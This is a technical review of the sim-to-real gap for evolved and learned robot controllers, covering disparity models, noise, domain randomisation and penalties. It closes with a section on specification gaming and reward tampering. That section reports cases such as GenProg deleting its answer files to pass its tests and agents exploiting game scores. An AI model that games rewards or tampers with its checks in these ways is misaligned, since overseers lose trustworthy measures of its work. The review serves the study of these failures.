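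*Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes a project that measured the disparity between simulation and reality across designs of a flapping robot, whose motion is hard to model. It also describes a project that built robots from living tissue, measured how the simulated designs performed in reality, and fed the results back into the simulation as constraints.

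### Continuing evolution on the robot

Another approach is to evolve controllers in simulation and then run the last few generations on the robot. Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues warn in *Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach* that these generations may not correct a behaviour that evolved to exploit a simulator flaw.

The quadruped's maps suggest why. A controller from the false peak and its slightly mutated offspring all lie in a region where the real robot walks badly. None scores much better than the others, and the real peak may be too far away to reach in small steps. The ten steps of local search in the table fit this explanation, because they helped but fell well short. However, this was a short search on one small robot, and a longer one might have escaped the false peak.

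Fine-tuning makes more sense when the simulated behaviour already partly works. In *RoboBridge* (2026), task skills evolved in simulation and were then revised after each of ten real episodes per task. In tests of 15 trials on each of three tasks, the simulated skills helped even without revision, and revising them on the robot helped further.

Evolving entirely on the robot avoids the reality gap, as *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) notes, but 30,000 ten-second trials would take 83 hours of continuous walking.

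### Correcting the simulator with robot data

Real trials can also improve the simulator. Valsalam and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Researchers can record the robot's sensor readings before evolution starts and use them to set the simulated readings, or run trials throughout evolution and update the simulator as they go.

*Damage recovery for robot controllers and simulators evolved using Bootstrapped Neuro-Simulation* (Leonard, 2019) studies an extreme version of the second method. This version starts with random controllers and an untrained simulator, which learns as selected controllers run on the robot.

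Because the simulator keeps learning, it can adapt when the robot changes. Leonard found that the method let both a wheeled robot and a more complex legged one recover from damage. A disparity model can only steer the search towards gaits that the damage doesn't affect much, though Cully and colleagues' robot had enough of those.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis are sceptical about correcting simulators from a few trials. Their team tried three physics engines; all had reality-gap problems, and none was notably more accurate than the others. They argue that some effects are hard to add to a simulator afterwards. If a simulator leaves out air resistance, for example, 20 trials on the robot are too few to model aerodynamics well, but they may be enough to show which gaits to avoid.

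But the transferability approach will miss the gaits that work best on the real robot if they are among those it avoids. Correcting the simulator could let the search find them.

A more modest correction leaves the simulated motion alone and learns one missing quantity. Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, wanted a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, to use less battery power. Common simulators don't model the total power drawn from the battery accurately. In each round, the team:

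1. trained a network on all the robot data so far to predict the battery current from the motors' torques and speeds;
2. used its predictions as part of the reward while training new controllers in simulation;
3. ran the six controllers with the best predicted power use on the robot, for 160 seconds each;
4. kept the one that really used least power as a possible starting point for the next round.

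The controllers could also exploit the network's errors. To keep its predictions reliable, Nai and colleagues penalised each new controller for moving too differently from the one it started from.

Over four rounds, the team tested 24 controllers in 64 minutes of walking, not counting the original controller's comparison walks. The final controller used 24% to 28% less power than the original, depending on speed, after subtracting the power the robot uses with its motors idle. For comparison, the team trained controllers to minimise a standard formula based on mechanical power and heat in the motors. They also tested the best 24 of these on the robot, but the savings were only 5% to 12%.

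The formula's predictions correlated negatively with the real savings, and many controllers predicted to save power used more. The learned model's predictions correlated positively, although that comparison covers only the last two rounds, when the model had the most data. Even then, its predictions were too inaccurate to identify the best controller without testing on the robot. The fourth round was slightly worse than the third, and Nai and colleagues suspect that data from old controllers had become less informative.

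### Where the transferability approach can fail

The approach relies on predicting disparity from simulated behaviour. The quadruped's model used only distance, height and final direction. It would predict the same disparity for two gaits that matched on all three, even if only one depended on unrealistic slipping.

A weighted average also never exceeds the largest disparity measured so far, so the model underestimates a new exploit that transfers worse than any controller tested on the robot. The search may then favour that exploit until a real trial reveals the problem. Testing the most unusual controller in the population reduces this risk. An unsteady gait can also go differently each time, so a single trial may give a misleading disparity.

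The approach also depends on the simulator modeling some good gaits accurately. If its contact model is wrong for every fast gait, only slow ones are left to choose from.

The type of controller affects how many good gaits transfer. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* compares two controllers for a tall four-legged robot with three joints per leg. The open-loop one kept the legs in a fixed order. The closed-loop one had force sensors in the feet and adjusted each leg's place in its cycle, φ, at the rate

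dφ/d*t* = 2πω − α*N* cos φ,

where ω is the basic frequency, *N* is the force on the foot and α sets how strongly the leg responds. A loaded leg slows down or speeds up so that it tends to stay in position to support the body.

The open-loop controllers scored highly in simulation but lost much of that performance on the robot, while the closed-loop ones scored lower in simulation and kept nearly all of it. The closed-loop controllers were also more stable, and about as fast after a warm-up period. The method needed no disparity model or real trials during evolution. However, each system had only 10 evolved parameters, and the researchers had restricted the open-loop one to a regular walk.

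Even when the approach works, it may choose a cautious gait. The best possible distance was about 1,500 mm both in simulation and on the quadruped, and the approach found neither optimal gait. The team expects the best real gaits to be highly tuned, and those are probably hard to simulate.

Part of this caution is unnecessary. Disparity measures how much the simulated and real runs differ, regardless of which is better, so a gait that walks further on the robot than in simulation counts as untrustworthy. A model that penalised only gaits that do worse on the robot would keep such a gait, but it would have to predict the direction of the error as well as its size.

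### Choosing among finished controllers

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubt that any simulator will be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy. They would like simulators to give a confidence level with each score. They suggest running each gait under different settings, such as friction, or building a shared database of simulated and real results.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) proposes a similar method for choosing among controllers that have finished training. Training rewards usually level off and then fluctuate, which leaves thousands of versions with similar rewards. Researchers commonly try some on the robot and keep one that works.

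Khor and Weng instead record how much reward a controller earns in each state it visits in simulation. They then ask how low its average could be if the real robot visited those states in different proportions. A number *k* limits how far the proportions can shift. In simple cases,

worst case = average − √*k* × standard deviation.

Suppose a controller earns 1 in 90% of its states and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.9, but with *k* = 2.5 its worst case is about 0.43. A controller that always earns 0.85 has a worst case of 0.85, so it would be the better choice.

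Researchers tested 13 controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot stepping in place, and compared several predicted rankings with the controllers' ranking on the real robot. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The training reward correlated negatively with real performance. Testing in a second simulator, with or without a trained attacker, gave a correlation below 0.25. The worst-case estimate reached 0.55 at the best value of *k*.

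The team knows that value of *k* only because it had already tested all 13 controllers on the robot. With so few controllers, 0.55 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Khor and Weng also offer a proof that the worst-case ranking is at least as reliable as the simulator's own, but the proof compares upper limits on the two errors, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

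In a second test, five controllers walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator's ranking by overall reward matched the real ranking exactly, but its ranking by stability had a correlation of −0.3 with the real one.

Other recent work reports much better rankings. *DREAM* (2026) describes simulations rebuilt from the real scene to compare controllers for putting blocks in a bowl and packing fruit. The simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but they ranked three kinds of controller correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. A random ranking of three controllers would be correct one time in six. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations for a learned simulator, using 20 starting arrangements per task. Those arrangements resembled the simulator's training data,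 so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar situations.

The controllers in both of these studies learned by imitating demonstrations, while the humanoid's controllers came from a search that rewarded high scores in a simulator. The imitation-trained controllers had no opportunity to adapt to the simulator's errors, which may explain why their simulated scores were a better guide to real performance. But the humanoid's controllers were also versions of the same design with similar rewards, which makes them harder to rank in any simulator.

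## Training with noise, varied physics and varied ground

Selecting for transfer requires trials on a real robot during the search. An alternative that needs no robot until the end is to change the simulator from one trial to the next. A false force or a convenient patch of ground that helps a controller in one trial is then missing from another, so only behaviour that works in nearly all the versions can score well consistently.

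### Average score and worst score

Let *p* stand for everything that varies, such as friction, masses and the shape of the ground, and let *J*(θ, *p*) be the score of controller θ in that version of the simulator. Most researchers look for the controller with the highest average score,

max<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*p*</sub>[*J*(θ, *p*)],

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of versions. A more cautious search would maximise the worst score instead:

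max<sub>θ</sub> min<sub>*p*</sub> *J*(θ, *p*).

A search that scores robots by their average distance can select an exploit that a worst-case search would reject. Suppose an exploit carries a robot 20 m in one version of the simulator out of ten and 1 m in the other nine, for an average of 2.9 m, while an ordinary walker covers 2.5 m in every version. A search based on averages selects the exploit, and a worst-case search selects the walker. But the worst-case score depends entirely on the most extreme version. If the ground in one version is so slippery that the walker falls at once and scores nothing, a worst-case search will rank it below a robot that shuffles half a metre on any surface.

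If each trial's score is capped, one very high score can't make up for many failures, so the controllers with the highest averages are those that do well in nearly every version of the simulation.

### Minimal simulations and the envelope of noise

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, worked out this principle for evolved controllers. Jakobi observes that a simulator needs to be accurate only about the things a controller relies on, and therefore divides the simulator's contents in two. The base set consists of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. The implementation features are everything else the program needs to run, and they have no counterpart in reality.

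A controller will transfer if it depends only on the base set and can tolerate the simulator's errors in modelling it. Jakobi enforces both conditions with random variation. He varies the implementation features so much that no controller can depend on them and still score reliably, and he varies the base set slightly, by about as much as the simulator is likely to be wrong.

This variation has to happen between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and two colleagues had added more noise to a simulation than the real robot experienced, in every trial. Controllers evolved that made use of the noise (random jolts can free a robot stuck in a corner, for example), and they failed badly on the real robot. A controller can rely on noise that is always present, as it can on any other feature of the simulator, but not if the noise level changes from trial to trial.

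Jakobi tested the method on the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. The robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no T-junction. When the robot had gone far enough down one straight corridor, the program moved it into the middle of another, facing the wall. The walls in front of the robot and to its sides matched the real maze, but there was a solid wall behind it where the real maze had an opening.

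That false wall was an implementation feature. The sensors facing it gave high readings in some trials and low or random readings in others, so a controller did best by ignoring the wall. The corridor's length and width, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit stretch also varied between trials. For the base set, Jakobi slightly varied the wheels' speed and the infrared sensors' range.

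Each score was an average over ten trials. A false cue that helped in half of all trials would help in all ten only once in 1,024 evaluations on average. A run produced about 100,000 offspring, so such a cue could still have helped roughly 100 of them in all ten trials by chance. But the algorithm scored parents again every time they bred, so a high score due to luck was unlikely to last.

The search took about four hours and simulated more than 17 months of driving. Jakobi then ran one evolved network on the real robot 60 times, in corridors of three widths, and it turned the right way every time. The narrowest real corridor was 11 cm wide, although the simulated ones were never narrower than 13 cm.

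Jakobi hypothesises that a simulator built this way can be as inaccurate as its designer likes, because a controller that scores reliably in it will still transfer to reality. But a cruder simulator needs more variation, and with too much variation no reliable controller evolves. The designer also has to notice the implementation features before varying them, which Jakobi considers the hardest part because many are subtle by-products of the modelling. Thompson's circuit evolved to use a helpful effect on its chip, but a controller can't do this in a simulator if the designer left the effect out.

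### Eight legs and no added variation

A wheeled robot in a corridor is easy to simulate. Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* applied the same theory to an eight-legged robot with 16 motors, which had to walk forwards, turn away from objects on either side and back away from anything it bumped into.

The simulator added up the horizontal movement of the legs on each side of the robot, giving the most weight to the lowest legs, and didn't compute forces. This is wrong for most movements, since a leg in the air can't push the robot. But the fastest way to move in this simulator is to press the pushing legs firmly down and lift the returning legs as high as possible, which is also how a real robot should walk. The fitness function subtracted points whenever the robot was unstable or dragged its belly.

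Jakobi didn't vary the simulator in this experiment, although people often cite the robot as a success for random variation. The fitness test kept good controllers within the small range of movements that the simulator modelled well, and any remaining errors only made the real gait a little jerkier or quicker. The simulator could be badly wrong about clashing legs because no controller could earn a high score by clashing them. This defence differs from noise and works only when the designer knows in advance what successful movement looks like. Jakobi acknowledges that this may not be possible for many robots and tasks.

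Reliable controllers evolved in about 3,500 generations, or 14 hours of computing, and made the robot walk satisfactorily. Controllers worked even when they had evolved with an early bug that in effect applied the penalty for instability at random. The evidence for these results is Jakobi's own account, because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions.

Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, in *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, restricted the robot's actions instead. Their evolved networks could only choose between following a wall, turning left and turning right, which people had programmed and tested on real hardware. In a maze with two successive junctions, the five best networks solved 98% of trials in simulation and 95% on the robot. Networks that drove the wheels directly solved 79% in simulation and 81% on the robot, so they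 also transferred on average, though one fell from 79% to 56%. The restriction mainly made the task easier to learn. It also ruled out some good solutions, because networks with direct control could cut corners and sometimes finished faster.

### Noise in the motion and noise in the sensors

The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. When Gomez and Miikkulainen evolved pole-balancing networks without noise, all of them failed within a second of transfer. They compared two ways of adding noise. One disturbed the network's sensor readings by up to 5%, 7% or 10%. The other disturbed the motion instead, changing each new state of the cart and poles by between 0.5% and 1.2%.

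Sensor noise hardly helped. Only two of the 300 networks evolved with it could balance the poles for the full 100,000 steps after transfer. With 1.2% noise in the motion and the most accurate of five simulators, 91% of the networks succeeded.

Gomez and Miikkulainen explain the difference by whether the noise affected how the simulated poles moved. Networks trained with noisy sensors learned to steady the poles quickly, but the simulated poles always responded to a push in the same slightly wrong way. In the target system, the same pushes soon made the poles unstable. With noise in the motion, any push could lead to a range of results, so the networks had to learn to recover from all of them.

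At the higher noise levels, the networks that transferred could also withstand sudden pushes of more than 5 newtons, over half the greatest force they could apply themselves, and keep working when the shorter pole's length increased by about half.

This noise changed at every step within a trial, which seems to go against Jakobi's advice. But random nudges are unlikely to help a controller balance a pole, so there was little to exploit, and a trial of 100,000 steps contains a lot of variety. A bigger reservation is that the target wasn't a physical cart, which would add friction, delays and wear.

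Even well-chosen sensor noise can be unrealistic if the simulator generates it independently for each sensor. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two light sensors an inch apart and recorded them once a second for a minute. The correlation between their fluctuations was 5% with a bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb at two feet, and 98% in a dim room.

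Independent noise gives a controller a trick that may not work in reality. If it averages six sensors, independent errors partly cancel, and the noise shrinks by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Errors that all six sensors share don't shrink at all. Meeden therefore simulated each reading as

reading = true value + shared noise + the sensor's own noise.

Networks were evolved to point a Khepera robot at a light, in ten runs with each noise model. Performance dropped sharply on the real robot with both models, and the difference between them at that point wasn't statistically significant. With 5% total noise, the networks that had started with shared noise scored 0.795 after further evolution on the robot, against 0.763 for the others. With 10%, there was little difference. The correlations are convincing, but the improvement in transfer was small.

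### From noise to domain randomisation

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to a full physics simulator. It varies the simulator's physical parameters during training so that a controller can't rely on any single setting. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Sim-to-Real*, 2018) used it to train a four-legged robot, Minitaur, by reinforcement learning. They drew new parameter values at the start of every training episode and based the ranges on what they knew about the robot.

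| Quantity | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80% to 120% | They had weighed the parts |
| Inertia | 50% to 150% | They had only estimated it, from each part's shape |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% | Motors wear out |
| Battery voltage | 14.0 to 16.8 V | It depends on the charge |
| Delay | 0 to 40 ms | It was usually 15 to 19 ms but could fluctuate |
| Friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | Typical for rubber feet on carpet |

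They also shoved the simulated robot in a random direction every 1.2 seconds. Varying the parameters and adding shoves had similar effects, and both narrowed the reality gap.

Tan and colleagues also found that giving a controller fewer sensor readings kept it from relying on the simulator. Controllers with twelve readings did better in simulation than those with four, but worse on the real robot. Combining four readings with randomisation worked best. The team ran the top three controllers of that kind three times each on the real robot, and it trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

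### Varied ground

Sanders's worms had already benefited from new bumps in every generation. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues also varied the ground for ANYmal robots, but matched its difficulty to the controller's ability. They counted a terrain as passable at any moment when the robot was moving faster than 0.2 m/s in the direction of its command. The program was more likely to choose hills, steps and stairs that were passable between 50% and 90% of the time, so the terrain became more difficult as the controller improved.

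All the simulated ground was rigid, but the real robots walked through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water. They completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without the controller failing. They could also climb a 13.4 cm step while carrying a 10 kg load that the simulator had never included.

Part of the explanation is that the controller learned a reflex nobody programmed, lifting a foot higher after it catches on something. The left front foot rose at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, but as high as 22.5 cm after catching on a step. Because the reflex responds to unexpected contact, whatever the cause, it can also work on obstacles the controller didn't meet in training.

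Varied ground wasn't enough by itself. Lee and colleagues write that an accurate motor model and randomised physics, the usual method at the time, didn't produce robust walking on rough terrain. They gave the controller its recent sensor readings, from which it could infer slips and bumps. They also trained it in two stages. First, a teacher network that received the true shape of the ground learned to walk, and then the final controller learned to imitate it using only the real robot's sensors.

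A recent experiment shows that the variation has to match what will differ in reality. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes tests of three walking controllers in a hall built to resemble the Moon's surface. On flat ground all three did about equally well, including one trained without any randomisation, so that test couldn't show which was the most robust. On uneven ground, the controller trained with varied friction fell in some of its trials, while the one trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees learned to cross it. With only ten trials each, small differences would be hard to detect.

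### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Training entirely in simulation with randomised physics is now common for walking robots. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a typical setup for a four-legged robot. The setup runs 4,096 simulations at once, varies friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and masses between 80% and 130% of their normal values, and gradually makes the ground rougher.

Humanoid controllers are trained with much the same variations. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) lists the purpose of each one. For instance, varied friction prepares the robot for different floors, and varied motor strength and delay simulate motors that don't do exactly what the controller commands. Other variations are specific to one robot. *HuMBLE* (2026) randomised joint friction for the humanoid Atlas R1 because the robot's ankle mechanism tends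 to stick.

Training has also become very fast. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training two humanoid robot models to walk in that time with the learning algorithms FastSAC and FastTD3. The training used a mix of flat and rough ground, with varied masses, friction and delays. In the hardest setting, the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds. PPO, a standard algorithm, performed poorly with pushes that strong. Jakobi predicted this kind of limit in 1997. The amount of variation a search can handle depends on its algorithm, and better algorithms have raised the limit.

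The timing of the variation can also matter. *HuMBLE* trains robots to move in the style of recorded human motion, and rough ground from the start would have interfered with learning this style. The teacher's training therefore begins on a flat floor and adds random bumps only halfway through, to expose the controller to more ankle angles and kinds of impact.

### Errors that every version shares

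Randomisation can't remove an error that is present in every version of the simulator. For example, with a time step *h* of 0.01 seconds, the 0.1 kg block that sank into a springy floor could gain up to ten times the energy it arrived with. This maximum ratio is *kh*²/*m*, where *k* is the floor's stiffness and *m* is the block's mass. Varying the mass by 20% either way keeps the ratio between 8.3 and 12.5, so the exploit works in every trial.

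Varying the time step between 0.001 and 0.01 seconds has a much larger effect, since the ratio then ranges from 0.1 to 10. But the ratio still averages 3.7 over an even spread of time steps. This error always adds energy, so averaging cannot cancel it. Using the short time step throughout would be a better fix.

Ordinary randomisation doesn't vary the time step, the integrator or the softness of contacts. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) list nine things that their standard randomisation varies, including friction, masses, delays and pushes, but none of those three settings. They note that simulators often don't allow changes to contact softness during training.

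Tan and colleagues' original simulator for the Minitaur robot had unrealistic motors and no delay. Controllers trained in it did well in simulation but badly on the robot. Adding random shoves to the training didn't fix this, because the simulated motors were still wrong. The controllers transferred to the robot only after the team corrected the motor model and added the delay.

Cha and colleagues express this mathematically. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as keeping them fixed and adding a torque at the robot's joints that depends on the robot's state. Each setting *p* therefore corresponds to a function τ<sub>*p*</sub>(state). The difference between the simulator and reality is also such a function, and randomisation can fully prepare a controller for it only if some setting *p* produces it. For example, no combination of masses and friction values will reproduce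 a springy joint.

They solve this by generating the functions directly. At the start of each episode, the program gives a small neural network random weights, which stay fixed until the episode ends. The network turns the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 Nm. The controller therefore trains under one consistent set of wrong physics in each episode and a different set in the next, much as Jakobi recommended. Half of the simulations run without this disturbance, because otherwise the robot doesn't learn a proper gait.

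The team tested this method on TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kg. On the laboratory floor, it did no better than ordinary randomisation. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every controller trained with the random functions got across, and every controller trained with ordinary randomisation fell. In a simulation with springy joints and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, controllers trained with the random functions averaged 0.36 m/s, and those trained with ordinary randomisation made no progress. But the latter averaged only 0.42 m/s in the same test without springs, so they may not represent the best that ordinary randomisation can do.

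The random functions wouldn't necessarily stop a controller from exploiting the simulator. They can push the robot's body with up to 80 N, about 8% of its weight, but a false force from the simulated floor can be far stronger. That false force would also be present in every episode.

Training in several engines at once addresses shared errors more directly, since a bug in one engine is usually missing from another. Lei and colleagues argue that randomising a single engine keeps training close to the behaviour of that engine's contact solver and integrator, so they trained humanoids in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together. Their test in MuJoCo left out parameter randomisation, so it doesn't show whether training in several engines works better than training in one well-randomised engine. The engines are also less varied than their number suggests, because Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both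 use PhysX. Genesis follows MuJoCo's conventions for contact, which may have improved the MuJoCo results.

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any one of them. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than the best single simulator, and that training uses that mixture. If one simulator were exact, adding the others would widen the gap.

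### Timid controllers and guessed ranges

Wide variation limits a controller's performance even when it works. Suppose a robot will walk on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, where it could accelerate at up to about 7.8 m/s² (0.8*g*) before its feet slipped. If training includes floors with a coefficient of 0.2 and the controller can't detect which floor it is on, it has to keep its acceleration below about 2 m/s² to avoid slipping on any of them.

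Tan and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing controllers across many simulated conditions. Those trained with randomisation scored more consistently but lower on average. They concluded that randomisation is "not a free meal" and that people should use it only when necessary. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) likewise criticises current practice for producing an average solution that isn't tailored to any particular robot or environment.

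In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a humanoid trained with a narrow range of variation sagged and lost its rhythm under a 15 kg load. Training with a wide range made the robot conservative, even with RMA, a method that lets a controller estimate its conditions and adapt to them.

The researchers propose adapting the controller in a simulator learned from data, but a learned simulator can also be wrong. Theirs, a neural network, at first predicted steady walking for a controller that failed catastrophically in the conventional simulator they used as ground truth. Training the network on data from a variety of controllers brought its predictions close to the conventional simulator's results.

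The ranges should include the real robot and its surroundings, but their exact properties are unknown, so choosing the ranges is a matter of judgement. When Cha and colleagues widened the test conditions to 10% beyond the training ranges, the success rate of their randomised controllers in simulation fell from 94.1% to 89.5%.

### Patches and motion penalties

An alternative to randomisation is to fix each bug as it turns up, as the team with the vibrating soft robots did. A good patch removes the exploit completely without hindering walkers that don't use it, whereas randomisation makes every controller more cautious. But somebody has to notice the exploit first, and the next search may find another. Randomisation can protect against an error nobody has noticed, provided that it makes exploiting the error unreliable.

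Researchers also discourage strange movement through the score. Tan and colleagues used a simple version, in which each time step earned

reward = distance gained − *w* × Δ*t* × |motor power|,

where Δ*t* is the time step and *w* sets the price of energy. An energy penalty makes sense for a robot with a battery, but it is a poor defence against free energy. It charges only for work done by the motors. A creature that gets half of its push from a faulty floor pays for only the other half, so the penalty can make the exploit look efficient.

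Penalties on jerky motion target these exploits more directly. If a body part swings twice as fast over the same distance, Euler's method adds energy 16 times as quickly, and the square of the part's acceleration also grows sixteenfold. A penalty on squared acceleration therefore grows in proportion to the rate at which the simulator adds energy, however fast the part moves. Cha and colleagues penalise heavy impacts, unstable oscillations and jerky commands as well as energy use, which covers several of the movements that exploits tend to rely on. A smooth exploit, such as a steady slide on false contact forces, could avoid all of these penalties.

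Penalties also discourage good fast movement, and if they are too heavy, the best policy is to stand still. *CoRe-MoE* (2026), for example, trains a humanoid to walk on several kinds of terrain with a reward that compensates for this. The robot gets 3 points per step for staying upright and up to 2 for matching the commanded speed, and it loses points for tilting and rocking. A separate term, labelled "Don't wait", subtracts half a point whenever the robot should be walking and isn't.

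## Specification gaming, overfitting or modelling error

Researchers from different fields describe the same exploit in different words, and each description suggests a different fix. Someone who describes Sims's twitching swimmer as specification gaming will look for the mistake in what the designer asked for. An evolutionary roboticist would call it a reality gap and blame the simulator. Machine-learning researchers may say the swimmer has overfitted to its training conditions, which suggests training it in more varied ones.

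### What each description covers

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind count the training environment as part of the specification, so a designer who evolves a swimmer in badly simulated water has specified the wrong task. They argue that the underlying problem with Code Bullet's walker, which slid along with its legs hooked together, was "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designer assumed something false about the simulator's physics, probably without thinking about it. On this view, careful specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

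The roboticists' description starts from the gap between simulated and real scores. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to four sources: observations, actions, the way the world responds, and the reward. The swimmer's gap comes from the way the world responds. Sims's falling creature fits this description less well because it has no gap, although Liu and colleagues also list an incompletely modelled task as a cause of reward gaps.

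Overfitting is easiest to define by comparing two controllers. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two learned programs can both do well in training and then behave differently in a new setting. Sanders's worms are a good example, because both the skaters and the arched worms moved well on flat ground. The swimmer overfits only if real water counts as the new setting. Even then, more varied training, the usual fix, probably won't work, because every version would share the same integration error.

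The categories in the standard collection of anecdotes don't separate these explanations cleanly. Lehman and colleagues put the falling creatures under misspecified fitness functions and the swimmers under unintended debugging. But the first group also includes neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so the networks ignored the objects and used the last result to alternate between eating and not eating. This looks more like overfitting, because the reward was right and presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

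*AI Finds A Way* separates exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of an under-constrained environment, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". Its example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Rewarding it for hitting targets might have been harmless on a course without a lagoon, so the exploit could be attributed to either the reward or the environment.

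### Splitting the shortfall

A simple sum shows how the descriptions fit together. Let *F* be a controller's simulated score, *F*₁ its score in the same trial with correct physics, *F*₂ its score in the conditions where people will use it, and *W* the part of *F*₂ that comes from doing the intended task. Then

*F* − *W* = (*F* − *F*₁) + (*F*₁ − *F*₂) + (*F*₂ − *W*).

The three brackets contain, in order, the modelling error, the overfitting and the error in the measure. A ten-metre tower that falls over averages 0.5 m/s in all three settings without walking, so its whole shortfall is in the last bracket. If the swimmer moves at 1 m/s in the simulator but does not move in real water, its shortfall is in the first bracket. If we assume that Sanders's physics is correct, the middle bracket for the flat-ground worm is about half of its median fitness on flat ground.

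Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" to cover both reward loopholes and simulator bugs. The broad term is useful for assigning responsibility, because a designer can't dismiss a simulator bug as somebody else's problem, but it is less useful for choosing a repair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, separately from simulator bugs. It recommends checking the reward for a loophole if reward hacking is suspected, and suggests checking whether a scripted controller can reproduce the impossible behaviour if a simulator bug is suspected.

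A formal definition doesn't settle which of these labels applies either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites one by Skalse and colleagues, under which a stand-in reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of controllers in the wrong order. The definition of an exploitable learned simulator has the same form. The paper objects that knowing a reward is hackable isn't enough to predict whether the controller that training produces will be good, bad or catastrophic.

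### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Gaming a reward means exploiting a mistake in its design, as the boat did, while tampering means interfering with the process that computes it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates the two because they may need different remedies. A more accurate reward can prevent gaming, but preventing tampering may require better protection for the software and hardware that produce the reward.

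Some researchers use "tampering" more broadly, for exploiting any fault in how a reward is implemented. That would include an evolved player of the Atari game Q*bert, which found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The twitching swimmer might also count, since average speed was a reasonable measure but the underlying code was wrong.

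*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent tampers only if it inappropriately influences the reward function or the information that function receives. The swimmer doesn't meet this definition, because its simulated body did cross the simulated water and the fitness function measured this correctly. Feldt's aircraft brakes come closer to meeting it, since the overflow gave the fitness function a false reading of the force.

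Evolution has produced at least one clear case of specification gaming. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scored candidates in one experiment by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. According to Lehman and colleagues, one candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all the other candidates.

A bug in a simulated world can also allow tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention that some versions of Super Mario let a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of actions. A capable agent could use this to set its own score.

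### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the agent learns a goal that matches it only in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples on a grid while monsters chased it. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost a point for each collision. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points.

Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then collected fewer apples because it kept collecting shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

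More varied training is also the usual remedy for overfitting, but a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent stays competent and its behaviour fits some other goal. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck, and they call this capability misgeneralisation instead.

The flat-ground worm belongs in the same category as the stuck agent because on bumps it moves more slowly but doesn't skilfully do something else. The table applies each label to the three creatures.

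| Label | Falling creature | Twitching swimmer | Flat-ground worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming, including the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the designer wanted a worm for any ground |
| Reality gap | No, it falls over in both | Yes | Not one caused by faulty physics |
| Overfitting | No | Only if reality counts as the test | Yes |
| Reward tampering, strict sense | No | No | No |
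| Goal misgeneralisation | No, the reward was wrong | No, it can't swim in real water | No, it loses ability |

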